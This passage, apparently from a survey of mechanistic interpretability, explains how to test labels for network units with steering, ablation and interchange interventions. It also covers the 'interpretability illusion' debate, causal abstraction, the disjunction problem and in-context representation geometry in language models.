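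By Lormand's standard, only a failure under good conditions counts against a label, so the collapse of disclaimers at +1000 is very weak evidence. Among the steered strengths, Qwen's text stayed close to normal only at −500, where disclaimers fell from 87.5% to 72.9%, as the original label predicts. The Gemma result is harder to dismiss, because the push was only about a quarter of the activations' usual length and the text remained fluent, though fluent text does not guarantee that the network's internal state was normal.

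The objection applies less to ablation, because an SAE latent is already zero on most tokens. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that redundancy can hide a latent's real role. Suppose two latents both carry the information that a text is about coffee, and a later unit switches on if either is active. When both are active, ablating one leaves the later unit on, even though the network uses that latent. A latent that fails an ablation test may therefore still have the right label, so the analyst should ablate likely substitutes along with it.

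A successful test can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and others (2024) in which a direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a normally dormant part that could change the output. Changing the activations along this direction altered the answer as expected from the label, but through a route the network did not ordinarily use.

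A coherent, specific effect from a small change to a unit is generally better evidence about its label than any effect from a large change. An analyst can also set the unit to a value it took when the network ran on other real text. This keeps the unit within its normal range, although the value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the layer.

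## Testing a label by swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, sets a unit or direction to a value that the network produced on another input. Huang and colleagues used this method to test labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

### From a label to a prediction

The analyst first turns the label into a small causal model, a simple procedure for the task with a named variable for whatever the direction supposedly encodes. The analyst then tests whether changing the direction affects the network in the same way that changing the variable affects the procedure. The theory behind this comparison, causal abstraction, also applies to systems other than neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes its earlier uses on weather patterns and human brains, and compares large networks to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact.

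*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network receives four items and has to say whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. The causal model has a variable *L* for whether the first two match and a variable *R* for whether the last two match. The answer is "yes" when *L* and *R* are equal.

Suppose an analyst has labelled a direction *d*, of length 1, "the first two items match". The test has four steps:

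1. Choose a base input and a source input, and run the network on both.
2. Work out the causal model's answer for the base when *L* has its value from the source.
3. Run the network on the base again, but replace its value along *d* with the value from the source:

$$a' = a_{\text{base}} + (d \cdot a_{\text{source}} - d \cdot a_{\text{base}})\, d$$

4. Compare the network's output with the answer from step 2.

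Let the base be "cat, cat, dog, hen". *L* is true and *R* is false, so the answer is no. Let the source be "owl, pig, fox, fox". *L* is false and *R* is true, so the answer is also no. If *L* comes from the source and *R* from the base, both are false and the answer should change to yes. Neither input gives this answer on its own, so the network cannot produce it by repeating the source's answer.

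Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network and the causal model agree after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs where the network's output matches the causal model's}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

The table lists the four kinds of source for the same base. The last column gives the expected output if the label is wrong and the direction encodes the network's final answer instead.

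| Source: first two match | Source: last two match | Output if *d* encodes *L* | Output if *d* encodes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| no | no | yes | yes |

With one source of each kind, the wrong label would have an IIA of 50%, no better than guessing. But if an analyst used only sources whose last two items differ, the wrong label's IIA would be 100%. The test must therefore include some pairs for which the plausible labels predict different outputs.

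Swapping values is a stricter test than steering. Each value comes from another input, so the effect can't be due to pushing a unit to an artificial extreme. The causal model also predicts a particular output for every pair of inputs, whereas steered text only has to seem closer to the label.

### An effect the network never uses

Even so, a swap can succeed along a direction that plays no part in the network's normal computation. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and its state is always $(f, 0)$, where *f* is some feature of the input. The network's output equals the second neuron's activation, so it is always 0, whatever *f* is.

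Now swap along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a source with *f* = 1 into a base with *f* = 0. The source's value along this direction is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the base's is 0, so the new state is

$$(0, 0) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

Swapping values along the diagonal direction raises the output from 0 to 0.5, as if the network used *f*. The first neuron varies with *f* but is causally disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it never varies, though it could affect the output if it did. Swapping either neuron alone therefore leaves the output at 0, but the diagonal swap transfers part of the difference in *f* from the first neuron to the second. For a direction at an angle α to the first neuron's axis, the output after the swap is cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

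The diagonal direction seems to meet both of Freiesleben's conditions, because it is active when *f* is present and manipulating it changes the output. A label also needs evidence that ordinary changes in *f* reach the output through the direction. Swapping the whole state is a simple check. It gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0.

The value along the diagonal is normal, but the full state is not, since no input ever activates the second neuron.

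### Name positions in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found the same effect in real language models and called it an interpretability illusion. Their main example is indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 Small should continue "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

Kevin Wang and others had already traced how the model does this. In layers 7 and 8, a few attention heads (separate parts of a layer's attention mechanism) signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The causal model therefore needs one variable, the position of the repeated name.

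Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for this variable. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping values along it changes the output as the causal model predicts. They ran it on the residual stream after layer 8 and on the hidden neurons in layer 8, which contributed little according to the earlier analysis. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not appear in the training sentences.

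The model's lead for the right name is that name's logit minus the repeated name's logit. The table shows how much of this lead each swap removed and how often the swap changed which name had the higher logit. A loss above 100% means that the repeated name had the higher logit on average after the swap.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of lead lost | Preferences flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons: direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
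| Hidden neurons: only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Hidden neurons: the whole block | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that the name-copying heads can use | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: the whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The hidden block has 3,072 neurons, and its output weights combine them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions (three quarters) have no effect on anything later. The direction found with DAS was a nearly even mixture of a disconnected part (length 0.65) and a part that could affect the output (length 0.75), like the diagonal in the toy case. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect. Swapping the whole block slightly increased the lead for the right name, so the block does not normally carry the position signal to the output.

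The residual-stream direction did much better. Removing the part that the name-copying heads cannot use made little difference. The heads known to signal the position were also the only components whose contribution along this direction depended on which name came first.

In another check, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a block with random weights and added the change it produced to the real block's output. This reduced the lead even more than the original direction had. The effect evidently depended only on the block's position between the heads that send the signal and those that use it, not on what the block had learned.

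Makelov, Lange and colleagues also studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL. If the base prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the source prompt is about the Colosseum, a successful swap changes "Paris" to "Rome". They trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, covering eight relations. Swaps along these directions in the hidden blocks often changed the answer, but swapping the whole block or swapping along only the connected part had a negligible effect. The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), reports that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part and about 0.4 with the connected part.

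Editing a fact by changing a layer's weights can work in the same way, so Makelov and colleagues warn that a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

### The reply

The developers of DAS and several colleagues responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). Their most practical objection is to the measure. The direction in the hidden block had an IIA of only 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they regard the result as a failure to find anything. Their own run gave an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the hidden block. They add that a large loss of lead can mean very little, because a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the lead without changing the model's choice.

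That example is correct but doesn't resemble the data. GPT-2's average lead was about 3.3, or odds of roughly 27 to 1 for the right name over the other. Losing 46.7% of that lead reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change that rarely flips the preference. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually share a signal, so no single component needs to flip the answer. Still, anyone who required a high IIA would have rejected this direction, as well as a 100-dimensional version that flipped 13% of preferences.

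Wu and colleagues also object to the design of the factual recall experiment. A direction trained on one pair of facts only has to fit a causal model that returns the source's answer, and it would probably not work for other facts. This is the same ambiguity as between *L* and the final answer in the matching task, and testing on new facts should reveal it. The objection does not apply to the name task, which used new test sentences.

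They object on theoretical grounds that sound explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They take a three-neuron network from the original paper. An input *x* produces the state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals *x*. Both sides accept that the third neuron carries the signal. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), contains a part that cannot affect the output. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that vector from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

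The 20% depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is only 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' procedure rescales it to length 1, and the swap then gives

$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{5}} \cdot \frac{(0, 2, 1)}{\sqrt{5}} = (1,\ 1.6,\ 1.8)$$

The output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the whole effect remains. Wu and colleagues say in a note that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but this calculation shows the opposite. The rescaled test isn't much use in this network either, because it would also pass the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory. With only one output number, both directions leave the same vector behind.

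The reply's more general point does not depend on this example. Real inputs usually differ partly along dimensions that later weights ignore, so a sound direction may well include some of those dimensions. A large drop after removing the disconnected part is therefore a reason to suspect the label, but it does not prove the label wrong.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the supposed illusions are facts about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues partly concede this for their toy network, where rotating the axes makes the suspect direction look like the faithful one. They think it unlikely that the hidden block contains two subspaces that both carry the position and normally cancel each other out, since every hidden block between two communicating parts of a model would probably have to contain such a pair. The experiment with random weights supports their view.

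On balance, the mechanism is real, but there is only weak evidence that it would mislead a careful user of IIA. The danger seems greatest when someone trains a direction on a few examples, in a hidden block, and measures only shifts in logits. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where later layers receive everything earlier layers have written, and checking which components write to the direction. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and this later version, so the remaining disagreement may be mostly about the word "illusion".

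### Several explanations with perfect scores

Suppose that a label passes every swap on new inputs. Another label might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to check every candidate. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "A or B, but not both" perfectly. They tested two procedures for this task:

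- work out "A or B" and "not both A and B", then require both to be true;
- work out "A without B" and "B without A", then require either to be true.

| A | B | A or B | Not both | A without B | B without A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network matched both procedures with an IIA of 100%, and there were 159 perfect ways to assign the procedures' variables to its neurons. These explanations differ in content. When only one input is on, the second procedure records which one it is, but the first doesn't, because both of its intermediate variables have the same values whether that input is A or B.

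The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 that made no errors, and 25 ways to interpret their neurons as logical operations that fitted the activations exactly.

The task has only four input combinations, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model's inputs are far more varied, but the model also has far more places where an analyst could look for a match. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

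Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Several explanations may work equally well if the aim is only to predict or control the network's behaviour. But someone who wants to know what a neuron encodes can't treat "A or B" and "A without B" as interchangeable, because they are different contents.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

The analyst also has to choose which kinds of encoding to allow. DAS uses a linear map to rotate the layer's state, then swaps some of the new coordinates. In the simplest case, it swaps the value along a single direction. The definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated maps, as long as the analyst can reverse them to turn the changed coordinates back into a network state.

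Sutter and colleagues prove that, without a restriction on the map, any procedure for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer has a different state for each input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the procedure's steps can fit into the order of the network's layers.

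This is because, if every input has its own state, a flexible map can identify the input from the state, compute *L* itself and present the result as a coordinate. When the analyst changes that coordinate, the reverse map can return a state that leads to the predicted output. The map then computes *L*, although the label attributes that computation to the network.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps. In the matching task, linear maps had a much lower IIA in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps, so the linear result alone doesn't establish that *L* becomes harder to find in the third layer. The most complex maps had an IIA above 80% even on networks with random weights.

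For the name task, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps perfectly matched the causal model to versions of every size with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave an almost perfect fit from the start of training. Linear maps gave an almost perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

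The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that an analyst will find it or that it will work on new inputs. In the matching task, every kind of map stayed near 50% for a causal model that stored the first item, probably because the nonlinear map was too small. In the name task, the maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training.

### Getting a definite answer

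A claim about one neuron is less vulnerable to this problem than a claim about a whole layer, because the analyst swaps the neuron's activation directly and doesn't train a map that could perform the network's computation itself. A fixed direction has the same advantage if it was found without using the swaps, for example from a probe or an SAE latent. But if the analyst searches thousands of units or trains the direction on the swaps, they regain some freedom to fit the swap results.

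Limiting the search to linear maps helps, but it does not guarantee a single answer. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA with linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may learn part of the task. They are inclined to trust the linear results more, because those results follow the model's progress in training, but say they cannot formally justify this. Another drawback of the restriction is that a single direction would misdescribe a feature such as weekdays arranged in a circle.

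Requiring the label to work on new inputs seems the most useful restriction. It rules out maps that have memorised names, and probably also directions that fit only one pair of facts. A network with the same architecture but random weights gives a baseline for the score. Swapping the whole component shows whether the variable normally affects the output through it, although a real contribution could still be missed if two effects cancel out.

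If the unit, the inputs and the rival labels are fixed in advance, the test gives a definite result whenever the labels predict different outputs. In the name task, "the repeated name came second" and "the other name came first" are true of exactly the same sentences, so swapping values between those sentences cannot favour either label. Adding sentences with a third name might distinguish them. If two labels agree on every possible input and every swap, more swapping experiments will not help, and the choice between them depends on what one thinks makes a content correct.

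## Deciding whether content really changes with context

In the coffee example, Lormand could work out a better label from the contents of the pattern's units. A single unit or direction has no labelled parts, so the analyst needs another way to tell a wrong label from a real change of content. One way is to write out the rival explanations and compare their predictions in contexts the analyst did not use to write them.

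### Four explanations for a mismatch

Suppose a unit's behaviour fits its label in some contexts but not in others. There are at least four possible reasons:

- wrong label: the unit has one stable content, which the label misdescribes;
- mixed unit: several stable contents share the unit, because the analyst chose a poor part of the network to label;
- changed use: the unit has one stable content, but the network does different things with it in different contexts;
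- changed content: the unit encodes one thing in one context and something else in another.

| Explanation | What activates the unit | Effect of changing the unit | Result of trying other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The same thing in every context, under a better description | The same in every context | No better than the original unit |
| Mixed unit | Different things | Different | Several directions, each with one stable content |
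| Changed use | The same thing in every context | Different | Later parts of the network account for the different effects |
| Changed content | Different things | Different, and matching what activates the unit | No set of fixed directions with stable contents |

A unit might respond to coffee and promote words about coffee in recipes, but do the same for tennis in sports reports. This could be a mixed unit or a case of changed content. Only a search for other directions can distinguish the two. Changed content is the hardest of the four to establish because other directions may exist even if the search finds none.

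A network with fixed weights can still use a direction differently in different contexts. Apart from steps that rescale a whole layer, moving the activations a given distance along a direction always adds the same amount to the weighted sums that the next units compute. But those units also have other inputs, so a change that takes a unit over its threshold in one context may leave it far below the threshold in another.

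### The procedure

1. Choose the contexts in advance and combine each of them with each candidate content. If coffee only ever appears in cups, no result can separate "coffee" from "cup".
2. Record the unit's activation for every combination, and the effect of swapping in its value from another combination.
3. Using only some of the contexts, write the best version of each explanation.
4. Predict the activations and effects in the withheld contexts, and compare the errors. Withhold whole contexts, because new sentences from a familiar context are too easy to predict.
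5. Repeat the comparison for other choices of unit, such as a probe direction, latents from an SAE of another width or random seed, or a plane instead of a line. This also catches latents that fall silent through absorption.
6. Report the variation that no explanation predicts, and say which explanations remain possible.

The third step is harder for changed content than it looks, because predicting anything in a withheld context requires a rule for how the context determines the content. Suppose a unit stands for whichever person a text mentions first, so that it encodes Mary in one text and John in another. An analyst could say that its content changes, or could label it "the person mentioned first" and say that its content stays the same. The word "I" similarly follows one rule but refers to different people. For such a unit, the analyst can report both the rule and the person it picks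 out in each text, and it makes no further difference which of them is called the content.

### Coffee, tea and soup

A unit might read 0.9 for coffee in a cup, 0.1 for coffee in a jar and 0.9 for tea in a cup. If we label it "coffee", the unit seems to depend on context, because it responds to coffee in cups but not in jars. That label also doesn't explain the response to tea. The label "hot drink" fits all three readings without any change of content, but so do "something in a cup" and "coffee or tea in a cup".

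Four withheld phrases separate the three surviving labels. In the table, each label predicts 0.9 for whatever it covers and 0.1 for everything else.

| Withheld phrase | "Hot drink" | "Something in a cup" | "Coffee or tea in a cup" | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot soup in a mug | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| hot cocoa in a flask | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| iced tea in a cup | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
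| pencils in a cup | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | 0.445 | 0.405 | |

"Hot drink" is clearly the best label. If the reading for soup had been 0.1, the analyst might have tried "hot drink with caffeine" instead. That label would then need new withheld phrases, such as decaffeinated coffee, because the analyst would have used the soup reading to choose it.

The analyst should also check how the unit affects the network's output. If the unit represents "hot drink", replacing its activation in a sentence about iced tea with its activation from a sentence about a cup of coffee should make the network more likely to mention steam or a burnt tongue. If this happened in stories but not in lists of ingredients, and the unit's activations fitted "hot drink" in both, the best explanation would be that the network uses the same content differently in the two contexts.

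The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026) describes a similar relabelling of a real latent in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. The latent is one of those active on "growing" in the *Moby Dick* phrase "growing grim in the mouth". Its automatic label is about physical actions and states involving force or effort, which hardly fits the phrase. Its top examples include "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and Grindrod suggests that it responds to verbs that take a body part as an argument. This label fits both the *Moby Dick* phrase and the top examples. Nobody has reported testing it on withheld phrases. A test could start with "her car stalled" and "his hair thinned", the second of which has a body part but involves no effort.

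### A concept the analyst lacks

The analyst may not know the right concept. Suppose a network monitors a physical system, and one of its units tracks entropy, which roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what one can observe. An analyst who has never studied thermodynamics notices that the unit's activation rises when the system gets warmer and when two different gases mix at a constant temperature. They call the unit polysemantic and label it "warmth or mixing gases".

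That label makes some wrong predictions. Ice melts at a constant temperature and no gases mix, yet its entropy rises. Removing a partition between two samples of the same gas, at the same temperature and pressure, lets the samples mix but leaves the entropy unchanged. The better label also predicts amounts. Mixing half a mole each of two ideal gases raises the entropy by

$$\Delta S = R \ln 2 \approx 5.8 \text{ joules per kelvin}$$

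where *R* is the gas constant. Heating one mole of a gas such as helium at constant volume raises it by $\tfrac{3}{2} R \ln (T_2/T_1)$, which comes to the same amount if the temperature goes from 300 to 476 kelvin. If the unit tracks entropy, these two very different events should raise its activation equally. "Warmth or mixing gases" gives no reason to expect this.

If an analyst keeps finding unlike things that activate a unit, and the activations fall in a regular order, this suggests one unfamiliar content at least as strongly as several familiar ones. An analyst who lacks the concept for that content could still notice the order and look for a quantity that explains it.

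### Fodor's disjunction problem

The main objection to this approach is that a suitable relabelling always exists. If the label "coffee" fails for a jar of coffee, the analyst can change it to "coffee in a cup or tea in a cup", and add another alternative each time the label fails. With enough alternatives, any unit has one stable content, so any apparent context dependence could be blamed on a wrong label.

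Philosophers encountered this difficulty in causal theories of content, which hold that a symbol means whatever causes it. Dogs may cause a mental symbol X, but so may a fox at dusk or, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a blow to the head. The disjunction problem is that, on the simplest causal theory, X then means *dog or fox at dusk or blow to the head*, so nobody can apply it wrongly. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the problem also arises without false belief. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can cause X too, and a theory has to explain why X does not mean that question.

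Fodor proposed an answer, called asymmetric dependence, in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Foxes cause X only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing X, foxes would stop too, but dogs would go on causing X if foxes stopped. X therefore means *dog*.

An analyst can try something similar on a network by disabling one route to a unit and checking whether the unit still responds through the others. Ronge and colleagues' "coffee" latent responded to the string "coff" in both "coffins" and "coffeeshop". Its content would be the string if disabling earlier features for the string removed both responses and disabling earlier features for the drink removed neither. If a neuron responds to dog noses and metal poles, and each response remains when the other is removed, neither response is an error that depends on the other, and the neuron is probably mixed.

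A more direct way to limit disjunctive labels is to test them on contexts the analyst didn't use when writing them. The label "coffee or tea in a cup" fitted every known reading but then failed on soup, cocoa and iced tea. A list can describe the cases the analyst has already seen, but it doesn't predict new ones.

A penalty on label length also helps, even on known cases. The analyst can add the length of the label to the cost of correcting its errors:

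$$\text{cost} = \text{bits for the label} + \text{bits for its errors}$$

Suppose a unit is active in 40 of 100 contexts. Naming one context takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, so a label that lists all 40 takes about 266 bits and has no errors. The label "hot drink" with three exceptions needs about 20 bits for the exceptions, so it is shorter than the list if the two words take fewer than 246 bits.

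Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, use penalties of this kind, together with withheld data, to compare accounts of how a language model learns from its prompt. One of their measures, the Bayesian information criterion, is

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

where *k* is the number of free parameters, *n* the number of data points and $\hat{L}$ the best likelihood the account achieves. Lower is better. An account with eight parameters beat one with five, so a penalty does not always favour the simpler account.

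A longer label is likewise justified if it predicts responses better. "Dog noses or metal poles" would be a better label than "dog noses" if it predicted responses to new breeds and new poles. And if separate labels for recipes and sports reports predicted responses to withheld texts better than any single label of comparable length, the claim that the content was misassigned would be wrong.

Length depends on vocabulary, though. A physicist can say "entropy" where the analyst in the example above needs a paragraph, and a language could have a single word for coffee or tea in a cup. The penalty therefore makes sense only if the analyst fixes the vocabulary before seeing the results.

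Even then, some choices between labels remain open. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan writes that existing informational and teleological theories are not enough to pick out fine-grained, determinate content. For example, if every hot drink in the test texts gives off steam, a unit's activations cannot show whether "hot drink" or "steaming drink" is the right label. An analyst may not need to distinguish the two, but should report that the test did not distinguish them.

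### Words that take on a new geometry

The best-known possible example of content changing with context involves patterns for whole words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence of words from a long random walk on the grid, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model had to predict a valid next word.

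The researchers averaged each word's activations over a window of the last 50 tokens. They then plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the perpendicular directions in which they vary most. After enough text, the plot of a late layer looked like the grid. To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average for word *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly.

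Park and colleagues conclude that a model can replace the meanings it learned in training with meanings from the prompt. In one version of their experiment, the prompt placed words in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The model's representations of the two words were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides around layer 26, as in the ring.

Their experiment with days of the week suggests a less drastic change, in which the prompt adds a structure without erasing the old one. They put the seven days on a ring in a shuffled order. The usual weekly circle stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model could still learn to follow the new order. An analyst who looked only at the weekly circle would have found the same content as before.

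### Neighbour mixing

It may be possible to explain the grid without new meanings. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) points to two kinds of attention head in the same model. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model can predict "bird" when "apple" appears again, which is always a valid step on a random walk.

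Previous-token heads would also produce the geometry. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so averaging the vectors for "apple" over many occurrences gives "apple" plus a blend of its neighbours. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors with 4,096 entries and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. The first two principal components then showed a clear grid.

The arithmetic is easy to follow on a ring of ten words. Let $e_i$ be the original vector for word *i*, with all ten perpendicular and of length 1. After mixing, the vector for word *i* is

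$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1})$$

The cosine similarity between two words is now 0.67 for neighbours, 0.17 for words two steps apart and 0 for all others. These similarities form a ring, but each direction $e_i$ still stands for the same word as before. Only the mixture of directions in each word's pattern has changed. It now includes the word's neighbours, much as the coffee pattern in Smolensky's example included the porcelain of the cup. On Lormand's reading, the new pattern for "apple" would have a stable content, something like *apple, next to bird or sand*.

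Arditi zeroed the outputs of selected heads to see which ones mattered. Accuracy here is the total probability that the model assigns to valid next words.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Removing random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. The grid remained even when the model lost more than half its accuracy, which counts against the idea that the geometry alone produces the predictions. But the explanation is incomplete, as Arditi acknowledges. Previous-token heads work from the start of a text, but the grid becomes clear only much later.

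Copying probably isn't the full explanation either. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which some pairs of neighbours never occurred together in the prompt. The model had no earlier example of the steps between them to copy, but it still predicted them.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also argue that copying is not enough. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words, and found the two shapes in perpendicular subspaces of the activations. Principal components are perpendicular by construction, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. They also inserted late-layer activations from a prompt about one graph into a prompt about the other. This made the model more likely to predict steps that were absent from the second prompt, but it had probably seen those steps in the first, so the activations could have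 carried copied words. Their steering experiment was better controlled. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to a ring prompt recovered 45% of the preference for the grid, while random and shuffled directions had almost no effect. They conclude that copying and some representation of the whole graph operate together.

### New content or new use

A reorganised pattern might also have no effect on what the model does next. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a context if it helps cause the response there, and inert otherwise. They reproduced the new geometry in four open models and then gave the models tasks that depended on it.

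In one task, the model had to name a valid next word either directly after the walk or after a few formatting tokens. The models did well directly after the walk and struggled after the formatting tokens, though the geometry was about equally good in both cases. In another task, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid", and asked for a new case. The models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models got more than 75%, so difficulty with the rule cannot explain all the failures.

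Under Freiesleben's second condition, a pattern that does not affect the model's answers does not represent the grid in these tasks, however clearly it appears in a plot. It would be premature to say that "apple" now means a place on a grid if the model cannot use that place to answer a question.

More examples in the prompt can change this. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, added up to 32 solved examples, each with the same kind of graph but a new arrangement of words. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested. They also trained probes to tell which words were neighbours. Newly trained probes did about equally well however many examples the prompt contained, so the information about the graph had not improved.

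But the location of the information changed when the prompt contained examples. Probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, even for the same walk. The subspaces read by probes for prompts with and without examples overlapped less than those for prompts with similar numbers of examples, and the activations had shifted in a direction nearly perpendicular to the original subspace. Relative to erasing a random subspace of the same size, erasing the subspace also hurt predictions more when the prompt contained examples.

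The results are consistent with the content staying the same but moving to a new location when the prompt changed, while how much the model used it also changed. The move is context dependence only in Lormand's weaker sense. An analyst with one fixed probe would have concluded that the model had lost track of the graph. Retraining the probe in each context is a simple way to detect such a move, and this check matters for reports such as *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), on directions that seem to encode factuality.

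### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

An SAE cannot show a latent changing direction, because training gives each latent one fixed direction. If a word's pattern changes during a text, different latents become active instead. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) identifies two further assumptions in the usual training loss. The loss adds up a separate penalty for each token, which amounts to assuming that the concepts at one position are independent of those at earlier positions. It also assumes that the number of active concepts stays about the same throughout a text.

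Neither assumption fits the two language models studied. The activations at each token overlap heavily with earlier ones, and the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of their variance. The number of dimensions the activations occupy also grows steadily through a text.

A fixed limit on active latents could produce false context dependence. An SAE that allows 64 active latents per token has the same limit at the tenth token as at the thousandth. If the later activations contain more features, the limit may exclude some of them, and an analyst would see a latent become inactive although its feature was still present. A probe for that feature on the raw activations could reveal the mistake.

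Lubana and colleagues propose a method that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new:

$$x_t = x_{\text{predictable},t} + x_{\text{new},t}$$

Only the new part has to be sparse. They tried the method on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb and "the old" are the people who crew the boat. Grouping the words by their SAE latents gave the wrong reading, with "man" as a noun, while grouping them by the predictable part gave the correct one. An analyst with only the SAE might have thought that the model misread the sentence.

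The predictable part also showed the graph most clearly in a version of Park and colleagues' task. The method may contribute to this result, because it builds that part from a weighted average of earlier tokens, and averaging alone could mix in a word's neighbours. Replacing one word's predictable part with another's changed the model's predictions as the graph required for four of nine words. No other code tested allowed such edits, but they failed for the other five words, so the method has not yet isolated what the model uses.

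### Holism about meaning

Some philosophers would reject the search for stable contents. According to holism, a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to many or all other words in the language. Grindrod argues that language models embody a form of holism, since they place words with similar meanings close together. If these relations fix a word's meaning, "apple" does change meaning when its nearest neighbours become "bird" and "sand".

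Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected that holism makes meaning unstable. If every relation counts toward meaning, a small change anywhere alters every meaning, and no two people mean quite the same by any word. Holists usually reply that similar meanings are enough, but they then need a way to compare words across different spaces. Grindrod proposes comparing nearest neighbours. A word's meanings in two spaces are similar to the extent that its neighbours are the same in both, even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

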